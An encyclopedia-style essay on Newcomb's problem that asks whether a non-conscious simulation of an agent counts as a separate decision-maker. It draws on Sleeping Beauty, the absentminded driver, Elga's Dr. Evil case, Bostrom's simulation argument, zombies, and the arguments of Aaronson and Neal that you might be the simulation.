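# Whether a non-conscious simulation of an agent counts as a separate decision-maker in Newcomb's problem

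## Newcomb's problem and what it means for a simulation to decide

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A predictor forecasts which of two options you will take and sets the prize money accordingly before you choose. The usual statement of the problem doesn't specify how she makes the forecast. She might simulate you by running a process that decides the way you do and noting what it picks. Philosophers disagree about whether such a simulation is a decision-maker in addition to you, especially if it has no conscious experience.

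### The two boxes

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. If the predictor expected you to one-box, she put the million in the opaque box. If she expected you to two-box, she left it empty. You know all this and that her predictions are reliable, but you don't know what she predicted.

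| | She expected one-boxing | She expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out some conditions that usually go unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. You have ample time to think after she has filled the boxes, and you may change your mind. You care only about the money you get on this one occasion, so you have no reason to build a reputation for later rounds.

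Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. Suppose the predictor is perfect. Given that you one-box, the probability that the opaque box holds the million is 1; given that you two-box, it is 0. So the expected values are:

- One-boxing: 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

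According to EDT, then, you should one-box, by a wide margin. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever option you take, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing is better whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor filled the box before you began to deliberate, and nothing you do now can reach back and change that. A causal decision theorist therefore uses a single probability, q, that the million is in the box, and applies it to both acts:

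- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is. Decision theorists say it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it pays more in every state the boxes could be in.

CDT still recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is perfect, because it compares what each act would bring about with the contents of the box held constant, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't enter into that comparison. Nobody who faces a perfect predictor ever leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* denies that this reduces the choice to a million or a thousand. If you are certain to one-box, q is 1 and you will get $1,000,000, but you would have got more by taking both boxes. If you are certain to two-box, q is 0 and you will get $1,000 instead of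 the nothing you would have got by one-boxing.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the causal argument with an informed friend. She helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which option would pay you more. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. According to the argument, you have no reason to wait for her signal, because you already know what it will be.

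One-boxers can reply that they end up rich. The textbook's answer on behalf of two-boxers is that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. One-boxers faced a full box, so they had better options than two-boxers did, and they picked the worse of those options. This answer works only if the choice does nothing to fill the box, and prediction by simulation gives us a reason to doubt that.

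*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters, including his case against relying on evidence alone. In Nozick's example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing scholarship would be a sign of the gene, so he picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice changes what the man should believe about his father but doesn't change who his father is. Nozick concluded that what matters for dominance is whether an act influences the state of the world, and that a correlation between them isn't enough.

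He did not think this settled the matter. He warned that a clear case cannot settle an unclear one unless someone also explains why the unclear one is less clear. Of the first 148 letters from readers, all sent before he wrote his comments, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The rest proposed cheating or called the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

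Both camps can agree that if you could choose your character before the predictor examined you, you should make yourself a one-boxer. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call the policy that looks best from this earlier standpoint the ex ante optimal policy, which in Newcomb's problem is to one-box. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still hold that, once you stand in front of the boxes, one-boxing gives up $1,000.

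### How a predictor could simulate you

Nozick imagined the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain. Measurement alone predicts nothing, though; she also has to get from the measurements to a choice. She might do it with statistics. Neal discusses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and on the strength of the answer leaves the opaque box empty. Philosophy students two-box, and so does this one. (Neal complains, fairly, that a student who knew her classmates' views could deduce that the box was empty before choosing, so this isn't a proper Newcomb problem. It does show how little a predictor may need.)

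The predictor might also simulate the decision in advance. David Lewis, whom Neal quotes, wrote in 1979 that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation". To find out whether Lewis will take his thousand, a predictor could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and watch what it does. Neal describes a computerised version, in which the predictor scans your brain and body in an examination room. While you wait there, a powerful computer simulates your coming deliberation faster than you will carry it out. The simulation has to include the room, since something as small as a broken pencil lead might change your thinking. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on the result, and then you walk in. The original is the flesh-and-blood person who walks in and gets paid.

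Lewis's replica could be a living human, copied atom by atom, and hardly anyone would deny that such a being has experiences. People disagree about whether a computer replica would have them.

Under functionalism, the computer's case looks much like the replica's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role the state plays in its system, whatever that system is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps and contrasts them with diamonds. Anything that does a mousetrap's job is a mousetrap, but a stone as hard and clear as a diamond may not be one. A person could accept functionalism about belief and desire but not about experience. The version that matters for Newcomb's problem covers experience as well. It holds that anything with the right functional organisation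 has experience, so a sufficiently faithful simulation of you is conscious.

Those who reject functionalism about experience can describe a zombie, which in philosophy means a being that functions exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. It winces, complains of headaches and can argue about Newcomb's problem. The zombies in most philosophical discussions are physical duplicates of people. A computer zombie is a less exotic idea, because it requires only that experience depend on something a computer lacks, such as living tissue.

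Some argue that you should one-box because you can't rule out that you are the simulation, in which case your choice determines whether the box is filled. Neal, who assumes functionalism, accepts a version of that argument. He recognizes that it would fail if the simulation were a zombie and you knew that you were not, because you would then know that you were not the simulation.

### What "not conscious" can mean

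That objection is only as clear as the phrase "a simulation that has no experience", and the phrase runs together several quite different arrangements.

The predictor may have used a coarse model that gets your choice right but reproduces little or nothing of how you reached it. Cassandra's rule about philosophy students is very coarse, and nothing in it corresponds to your recalling an argument, finding it weak and going back to the other one. Such a model predicts your choice without simulating you, and a functionalist will agree that it has no experience, because it lacks anything close to your functional organisation. The boundary between prediction and simulation isn't sharp, though, since a predictor could track every argument you consider and leave out your sore back.

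A functionally exact simulation without experience has a counterpart to each step of your deliberation, including whatever steps lead you to announce that you are conscious. Such a simulation is a philosophical zombie, and it can exist only if functionalism about experience is false. The objection to the simulation argument is hardest to assess in this case, because the simulation matches you in every respect that affects which boxes you take.

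A predictor can also reason about a computation without running it. You don't need to add anything to be certain that a program that sums two odd numbers will report an even number. In the same way, a predictor with a full description of your decision procedure might prove that it ends in one-boxing without carrying out its steps, in her head or on a machine. Her proof is about your procedure itself, whereas Cassandra relies on what people like you tend to do. Nothing anywhere goes through your deliberation, as it would if she ran a zombie. Functionalists and their opponents can agree that no experience occurs, since there is no working system for it to belong to. Fallenstein uses the term "logical zombie" for a possible person whose computation is never run.

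"The simulation isn't conscious" may be an obvious truth about a crude model, a contested thesis in the philosophy of mind, or a remark about a simulation that never took place. An argument that succeeds against one of these may fail against the others. Neal suggests, without arguing for it, that you should treat prediction by a zombie in the same way as prediction by categories. That may be right, but the zombie carries out your entire train of thought and Cassandra's rule carries out none of it, so Neal's suggestion needs an argument that this difference is irrelevant to what you should do.

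### Two senses of "decision-maker"

"Decision-maker" is ambiguous too. In a thin sense, a decision-maker is a procedure that takes in a description of a situation and returns a choice. Cooper and colleagues build their formal framework around something like this. They represent the agent by a policy, which gives the probability of each available action. Other parts of the world, which they call dependants, have policies that are functions of the agent's policy. If a dependant's function returns the agent's own policy, the dependant is effectively a copy of the agent. The definition contains no condition about experience. Cooper and colleagues also raise the possibility that whether you should identify with a thing depends only on its behavioural or functional properties. In that case, even a bare prediction in the predictor's mind might be something you should identify with.

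In a more demanding sense, a decision-maker is a subject who deliberates and has something at stake in the result. Unlike a person, a spreadsheet that returns "take both boxes" is not a decision-maker in this sense, even if it does so reliably.

An exact simulation without experience is clearly a decision-maker in the thin sense, because it runs your decision procedure. Whether it is also one in the thick sense depends on what deliberating and having a stake require. If believing and wanting depend only on function, the simulation believes that there are two boxes and wants the million, though it doesn't feel the wanting. If wanting requires some experience, it wants nothing. A coarse model isn't a decision-maker even in the thin sense, because it doesn't run your decision procedure, though it may return the same answer. A computation that nobody runs is hard to classify, because the procedure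 is yours and the predictor knows its output, but nothing has executed it.

Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses. An author who says that the simulation "chooses" may mean only that the million depends on its output. A critic who replies that a zombie cannot choose anything may mean that no one is there to do the choosing, in which case both can be right.

It helps to ask separately whether you could be the simulation, whether your choice settles its output, and whose payoff it is choosing for.

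Whether you could be the simulation depends on what your evidence lets you rule out, and your experience seems to matter most. If you are certain that you are conscious and that the simulation is not, it seems you can rule out being the simulation.

Even if you are sure that you are the original, you could still hold that your choice settles the simulation's output. The simulation has already finished by the time you deliberate, so you don't cause its output in the ordinary way. But if you and it carry out the same procedure on the same inputs, you cannot reach different answers. Cooper and colleagues distinguish this view from the hypothesis that you might be the simulation, under which you influence either your own physical act or the prediction, but never both. If you instead choose what a shared procedure returns, you influence both at once. Experience has no obvious role in this second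 hypothesis, since two runs of a procedure can agree whether or not either involves any experience.

The payoff raises a separate difficulty because only the original ever gets any money, and Neal expects the simulation to end soon after it decides. The million gives the simulation a reason to one-box if it cares about the original, who stands to gain $1,000,000 from its choice, but not if it cares only about what happens to itself. A zombie may have no welfare of its own to care about, so it is unclear whether it chooses on anyone's behalf, even the original's.

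## Which duplicates you could be: work on self-location, 1997 to 2004

You could have a complete description of the world, including how the original and the predictor's simulation came about, and still not know which of them you are. Philosophers call a belief about who, where or when you are a self-locating belief. The work that later writers applied to Newcomb's problem began with cases of memory loss and duplication, none of which involves a predictor.

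### Sleeping Beauty

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, as set out in Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you briefly on Monday only. If tails, they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, a drug resets your beliefs to what they were before the experiment, so you can't tell a Tuesday waking from a Monday one. You know all this in advance. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

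One answer is 1/2. You already knew that the coin was fair and that you would wake up at least once, so you learn nothing about the coin by waking up. This is halfing, the rule that a possible world gets no extra weight for containing more copies of you (here, more wakings). The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads. This is thirding, which gives extra weight to worlds with more copies.

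Elga argues for 1/3 in a way that doesn't depend on repeating the experiment:

- Suppose you woke up and learned that the coin had landed tails. It would then be either Monday or Tuesday. The two wakings feel the same, and exactly the same facts about the world hold in both, so you should find them equally likely. Tails-and-Monday is therefore as likely as tails-and-Tuesday.
- Suppose instead you learned that it was Monday. The researchers will wake you on Monday whatever happens, so they may as well toss the coin afterwards. You would then be judging a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and your credence in heads (your degree of belief) should be 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as likely as tails-and-Monday.
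- All three possibilities are equally likely, so each has probability 1/3.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each rule has an odd consequence. If a halfer with the credences in the table learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even if the coin hasn't been tossed yet. A thirder goes to sleep with credence 1/2 in heads, certain that she will wake up with credence 1/3, although she expects no new information and no lapse in her reasoning before she wakes on Monday. Elga accepts this. He explains that the date had no bearing on the coin before the experiment but does when she wakes, because if it's Tuesday, the coin must have landed tails.

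The dispute is still open. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds the case for 1/3 conclusive and derives it from a rule of conditioning on all one's memories. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both answers in favour of a hybrid. For someone facing a predictor, it matters more that halfers and thirders both divide their credence equally among the positions they can't tell apart within a single possible world. They disagree only when they don't know how many such positions there are.

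### The absentminded driver

Elga credits the name "Sleeping Beauty" to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who first learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. He also notes that the problem appears as an example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). They were studying decision-makers who forget, and they noticed that a forgetful person can face the same choice twice without knowing it. They give both 1/3 and 1/2 as answers to their version of the case and decline to pick one, but they point out that halfers, who answer 1/2, can be exploited. Suppose that at every waking somebody offers a halfer a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if tails. She accepts each time. Half the time she ends up with $1.10, and half the time she takes the bet twice and loses $2.

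Their main example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He needs the second exit on the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. At an intersection, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

If he has to choose the same action at every intersection, he should plan to drive on and sleep in the motel, because if he planned to exit, he would leave at the first intersection. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, so exiting now seems worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He has learned nothing and his preferences are the same, yet he wants to abandon the plan. The conflict remains even if he can randomise. At the bar, his best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each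 intersection, for an expected payoff of 4/3. On the road, he would believe with probability 3/5 that he was at the first intersection, and if he then chose a new rule for both intersections, he would want to exit with probability 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein offer one way out. The driver can treat whoever acts at the other intersection as a "twin-self" whose behaviour he can't alter from where he is. Suppose he expects this twin to follow the plan made in the bar:

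- Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he drives on from the first intersection, his twin's behaviour at the next is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. So driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to deviate from the plan. This depends on his counting as a thirder would. If he counted as a halfer would, he'd assign probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection, and driving on would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of the result, which Cooper and colleagues later built on, but don't claim that it dissolves the puzzle. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there was ever a paradox, arguing that planning and acting call for different considerations.

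An original and a simulation resemble the driver and his twin in that one way of choosing operates in two places, and whoever is choosing may not know which place they are in. Piccione and Rubinstein group two positions together in their model when the decision-maker can't distinguish them, and they attach no condition about experience. They allow that the driver may fail to tell the intersections apart even with his memory intact, because he can't work out where he is. They also mention an older interpretation on which the "decision-maker" is an organisation whose many agents all follow the same instructions. The mathematics would work equally well for a person and a zombie, but the model doesn't settle whether a person really can't distinguish herself from a zombie.

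### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, considers a case with two people at the same time instead of one person at two times. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.

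Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is Dup, and should surrender. Dr. Evil might object that he remembers being Dr. Evil, that his battlestation is safe, and that what happens to a duplicate doesn't concern him. But Dup has the same apparent memories and would reason the same way, and he would be wrong. Once Dr. Evil knows this, he can't rely on his memories to work out which of the two he is.

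Under Elga's general principle, Indifference, you should give equal credence to any two positions in the same possible world that are subjectively indistinguishable. Without the restriction to one world, you would have to find it as likely that you're a brain in a vat in some other possible world as that you're where you think you are, which Elga calls absurd. But if you know that the actual world contains a hundred brains in vats in your exact state, you should take very seriously the possibility that you're one of them.

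To get an exact half, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The coin makes no difference to the duplication. Elga makes three claims about the credence in heads that Al should have when he wakes up:

1. It should be 10%.
2. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is the original.
3. It should stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

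By claim 2, heads-and-original is one ninth as likely as tails-and-original, and by claim 3, it is also one ninth as likely as tails-and-duplicate. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since they add up to 90%, each gets 45%. That leaves 5% for heads-and-original and 5% for heads-and-duplicate, so Al is 50% confident that he is the original.

Elga acknowledges that claim 3 is the controversial one. He defends it with a variant in which only one of the two wakes up and the other stays in a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. If Al could trust his memories of being Al, he could conclude on waking that the coin had landed heads, but the duplicate would conclude the same thing after tails. Elga infers that Al learns nothing about the coin from waking up in this state, because somebody was going to wake up in it either way.

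Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. Having no idea which of two people you are, he argues, is different from knowing that the odds are even. He also finds difficulties in Elga's concept of evidence. Elga himself is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in his exact state, each facing torture if it surrenders, and the Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains facing torture if they don't, and so on.

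### Duplicates without experience

Elga defines "subjectively indistinguishable" partly by example. Two people in such states have the same apparent memories and are "undergoing experiences that feel just the same". A zombie might have the same apparent memories as a person, if having an apparent memory is a matter of function, but it can't have experiences that feel the same, because it has none. So if the Defense Force had added that Dup was a zombie, Indifference would not have applied to Dr. Evil and Dup. It would neither have required Dr. Evil to give any credence to being Dup nor forbidden him to, and we would need some other reason to include the zombie among the things he might be or to leave it out.

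The philosopher Nick Bostrom faced the same issue on a larger scale. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive to become vastly more advanced, almost none of the survivors want to simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that survive, f_I the fraction of survivors interested in running such simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

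f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand survives and only one survivor in a thousand is interested in running simulations, but that each interested civilisation runs a billion. That averages 1,000 simulations per civilisation, so about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom adds an indifference principle: if you know that a fraction x of such people are simulated, and have no information about which group you are in, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to knowing that a fraction x of the population carries a stretch of junk DNA that has no outward signs.

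The formula counts people with experiences, so Bostrom needs simulated people to have them. He therefore assumes substrate-independence, the thesis that experience does not depend on the material a mind runs on. He assumes only that replicating the brain's computations in fine detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would be enough to produce experience, not that anything that behaves like a human is conscious. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: New website*, quotes an exchange from that year in which a member of a mailing list pointed out that the indifference step needed an assumption of this kind. Bostrom agreed and said that he didn't argue for it.

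If substrate-independence is false because computers can't produce experience, no simulated being counts towards the fraction, however many of them there are. In that case, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2022, "our consciousness rules out the pure simulation hypothesis from the start" (quoted in Barta 2024, *Zombies in the Basement?*). A pure simulation is one in which the people are simulated too, rather than being biological brains wired up to a virtual world. Bostrom's comparison with junk DNA would also fail, because you could tell from your own experience which group you belong to, as you could from a genetic test. *Are You a Sim?* states the general principle that particular information about whether you belong to a group should override the proportion of people who do.

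### "I am conscious, and the simulation is not"

Applied to Newcomb's problem, the argument is that you are conscious and the simulation is not, so you are not the simulation. This is valid, since nothing can be both conscious and non-conscious, but it leaves open how sure you can be of the premises.

The inference is safe on almost any view when the simulation is only a coarse model of you. For example, you don't need a theory of consciousness to know that you aren't Cassandra's rule about philosophy students. The inference becomes controversial when the simulation is functionally exact.

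You can't support the premise that the simulation is not conscious by pointing out that you are conscious and made of flesh, because whether you are made of flesh is part of what you're trying to find out. Barta raises the possibility that only simulated brains have experience, in which case being conscious would be evidence that you *are* simulated. There's no particular reason to believe this, but as Barta notes, we have access only to the experience of whatever we happen to be made of, and we can't compare it with anything else. You therefore need an independent argument that computers lack experience, and such arguments are contested.

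Unless you're certain that the predictor's simulation has no experience, you can't completely rule out being it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, is sceptical that humanlike simulations would be conscious, but he quotes Chalmers's reply that even a sceptic should give the possibility perhaps 10%. Suppose you are 90% sure that the simulation has no experience, and you think you could be the simulation only if it is conscious. A halfer divides the remaining 10% equally and gets a 5% credence in being the simulation. A thirder gives double weight to the world with two conscious candidates and gets 10 ÷ (20 + 90), or about 9%.

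The premise that you are conscious looks much more secure. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) writes that we are surer of conscious experience than of anything else in the world. But his own view leads to the best-known objection to relying on this premise. He holds that physical causes explain everything we do, including what we say, and that experience is something over and above the physical. It seems to follow that a zombie version of you would say "I am conscious" for the same physical reasons as you do, and would be just as convinced. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. If you would be convinced either way, it is hard to see how your conviction could show that you aren't the zombie.

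The objection can target our justification for believing that we have experience without denying that experience exists. According to *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*, the most defensible form of the argument for illusionism (the view that consciousness as we ordinarily conceive of it is an illusion) targets only this justification. That is enough to challenge the inference, which requires you to be justified in ruling out that you're the zombie.

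Chalmers replies that the conviction isn't your evidence. In his comments on critics, he argues that if we knew about our experience only through a reliable mechanism, we could never be certain of it, because we couldn't rule out that the mechanism had failed. But we are certain, so he concludes that we must know it more directly, by what he calls acquaintance. You and the zombie form the same judgement, but only yours rests on acquaintance, because the zombie has no experience to be acquainted with. Tim Bayne objects that acquaintance fails to deliver certainty for the same reason that reliability does.

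In a variant of Elga's coma case, the duplicate is a zombie, and both Al and the zombie know the set-up. If the coin lands heads, which has a 10% chance, Al wakes up and the zombie stays in its coma. If it lands tails, only the zombie gets up. Al wakes, notices that he is having experiences, and concludes that the coin landed heads. If experience is evidence, his credence in heads should be 100%, not 10%, and Elga's third claim fails. But when the coin lands tails, the zombie goes through the same steps and announces the same result. Every conscious being who reasons this way is right, but the procedure gives the wrong answer 90% of the time.

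If Al should be certain, then two beings with the same functional organisation and the same inputs can have different evidence, and experience can justify a belief that would have arisen without it. If Al should stay at 10%, then evidence includes only what functional duplicates share. Anyone who holds this second view and thinks that zombies are possible must also hold that a person with a terrible headache could not be certain that she was feeling anything, which is hard to accept.

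If she is a functionalist about experience, she avoids that drawback, but she can't accept the case as described. On her view, the duplicate is conscious too because it functions as Al does, so Elga's original argument applies.

Chalmers would not use his reply to rule out being the predictor's simulation. He thinks zombies are conceivable, but he argues that in the actual world, systems with the same functional organisation have the same sort of experience, whatever they are made of. On his view, you can be certain that you are not a zombie, and a functionally exact simulation of you could be equally certain that it is not one, and be right.

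## The argument of 2005 and 2006 that you may be the simulation

Dr. Evil wonders whether he is the duplicate because the Philosophy Defense Force has told him that there is one. In Newcomb's problem, you know only that the predictor is very good, so you would have to infer from her success that she is running a duplicate of you. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that you can infer this and should therefore one-box.

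Aaronson had once belonged to a camp he calls the Wittgensteins, who reject the problem as contradictory. They think that if the predictor existed, you would have no free will and so wouldn't be making a choice. He now wanted a way to take the million without believing that the future affects the past.

### A copy defined by prediction

Aaronson begins by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By this definition, if something outside you can predict your behaviour as well as you can, it contains another copy of you. He compares this to arithmetic, where a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. The comparison is persuasive for choosing, since a process that gets from your reasons to your choice by the same steps has arguably made the choice. It's less persuasive for feeling, because a perfect simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything,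 and Aaronson gives no reason to think that experience is more like multiplication than digestion.

The definition doesn't yet show that a copy exists, because the predictor might be able to predict which boxes you take and nothing else about you. Aaronson tries to rule this out with an example. As you stand in front of the boxes, your mind drifts to Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told you off for hiding candy bars under your bed. To test how well the predictor can follow this, you count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, which is odd, and opening only one box would be an odd thing to do, so you one-box. To predict this by following your thoughts, the predictor had to know about the camp, the counsellor, the candy and your taste for puns.

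You could have used any other memory or feeling instead. Aaronson concludes that predicting this one choice is "you-complete". The term comes from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also let you solve all the others. Anyone who can reliably predict whether you will one-box can also predict everything else about you, so by his definition the predictor is running a copy of you.

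In that case, Aaronson argues, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. Pinching yourself won't help, because the copy does the same and reports the same result. If you are the copy, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and the cause comes before the effect as usual. He admits that it is mysterious how your free will could influence the output of the predictor's simulation, but he finds this no more mysterious than how it could influence your own brain's output.

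You can't escape by tossing a coin. Suppose you one-box with probability p, and the predictor, who knows p but can't foresee the toss, fills the opaque box with the same probability. Your expected winnings are then

1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p = 1. So the predictor needs to know only how likely you are to make each choice. Aaronson used this to answer a reader who thought that quantum randomness in the brain would defeat her.

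### Whether she has to predict everything

In the first comment, a reader called Wolfgang pointed out that the predictor has to forecast which box you will pick, not your feelings, and that she might need only a small part of your brain for that. Aaronson first answered that he defines a complete emulation of you as anything that can predict your behaviour, which doesn't settle how much of your behaviour she has to predict. His second, better answer was that you could base the decision on any feeling or memory you cared about, so anyone who can predict the decision must be able to predict those feelings and memories too. He compared this to the halting problem. If you could tell whether any program will ever stop, you could also tell whether it will ever reach a particular state, because you could rewrite it to stop exactly when it reached that state.

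But being able to consult any memory doesn't mean that you will. If you decide by thinking about dominance, the predictor may be able to leave out Camp Kirkville. Aaronson's reply does show that no short list of facts will be enough for every contestant. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, pointed out that people have limited computing power, so they can't make a choice depend on just anything about themselves. Cheshire Cat also noticed that the post showed how a predictor could be powerful enough to justify one-boxing without breaking the laws of physics, whereas in his replies Aaronson seemed to claim that she had to be that powerful.

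Aaronson partly conceded the point. He wrote that the predictor needs only enough power to predict how many boxes you will open and anything else about you or your surroundings that might affect that choice. In his view, she therefore creates another instance of you at least at the moment when you choose, and whenever you think about something relevant to the boxes, you should be unsure whether the thought is yours or the predictor's. He acknowledged that this gets "metaphysically weird".

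You can't use a detail missing from this more limited copy to tell that you are the original. Suppose that your back aches, and the predictor has omitted the ache because it has no bearing on which boxes you take. If you noticed the ache, concluded that you were the original, and took both boxes, your choice would depend on the ache, so she would have to simulate it after all. The same applies to anything else you might use to tell yourself apart from the simulation. But she only has to reproduce the part it plays in your reasoning. The simulation must register a sore back and draw conclusions from it, but nothing in Aaronson's argument shows that it must be in pain.

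Wolfgang jokingly raised a serious objection. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a contestant knew and accepted it. She could fill the box for everyone who did, without simulating anybody. Those contestants would then do better to take both boxes, because the argument's reason for taking one was that they might be the simulation. Aaronson replied only that the predictor business is brutal. He could have added that a contestant who has thought of Wolfgang's objection is no longer easy to predict, and that a predictor who still predicts such people correctly must be following their reasoning at least that far.

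The strength of this reply depends on the predictor's accuracy. EDT recommends one-boxing even if she is right only 60% of the time, but that accuracy gives you hardly any reason to suspect that she has copied you. Aaronson's argument therefore supports one-boxing only when the predictor is so accurate that copying is the best explanation of her success.

One anonymous reader preferred to explain that success by supposing that the contents of the box aren't fixed when you choose. In a simulated world, whoever runs the simulation can wait for your decision before settling what is in the box. Aaronson answered that the simulated boxes must obey the same laws as the real ones, at least as they appear to the simulated you. When he reused the argument in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Wolfgang asked what the simulated you will find on opening the box, and another reader suggested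 that the predictor might as well end the simulation by then, since she has her answer. Either way, you can't learn what is in the box before you choose, so you can't use it to work out beforehand whether you are the real you or the simulation.

### One chooser or two

Another commenter on the original post, Jeff Erickson, mischievously said he would assume that he was the simulation and take only the simulated first box, so that the real Jeff Erickson could have both real boxes. Aaronson objected that the real Erickson would also take only the first box, because the simulation is "the same" person.

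If you might be either of two separate choosers, Erickson's plan has the best result. The simulation one-boxes, the original two-boxes, and the original leaves with $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist who cared about the original's winnings would follow this plan if she knew which one she was. She one-boxes only because she doesn't know. Aaronson's reply to Erickson instead relies on the idea that the two can't choose differently, so your choice settles what both do. His post contains both ideas. He asks how you could possibly know whether you are the real you, but he also compares you and the simulation to water and H2O, and to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. If you and the simulation were one thing under two names, there would be no question of which one you were.

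Aaronson (2013) repeats both ideas in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on whether human choices might be physically unpredictable in a way that goes beyond mere chance. He sees no operational difference between a perfect predictor of you and a second copy of you, and he again calls the choice of boxes you-complete. He asks us to imagine the original and the simulation as "tethered together", with common interests. But he then asks how you know that you aren't the simulation, in which case your decision affects the predictor by ordinary causation.

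You could be tethered to a zombie simulation without suspecting that you are one.

### Neal's version

Neal published a similar argument in 2006, in the paper that also defends thirding. He uses it to warn that in thought experiments we grant a fantastic assumption and then keep reasoning from the ordinary facts it contradicts.

He illustrates this with John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a program by hand to produce replies in Chinese. Since the person doesn't understand the replies, Searle concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand them either. Neal thinks that the person and the room together embody a second being, which does understand Chinese. Critics find it absurd that this second being would still exist if the person memorised the whole program. Neal points out that a computer is at least a billion times faster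 than someone working by hand, so our experience of ordinary people doesn't tell us what to expect of somebody who could keep up with it. His predictor is similar, because a second being exists inside the process she runs.

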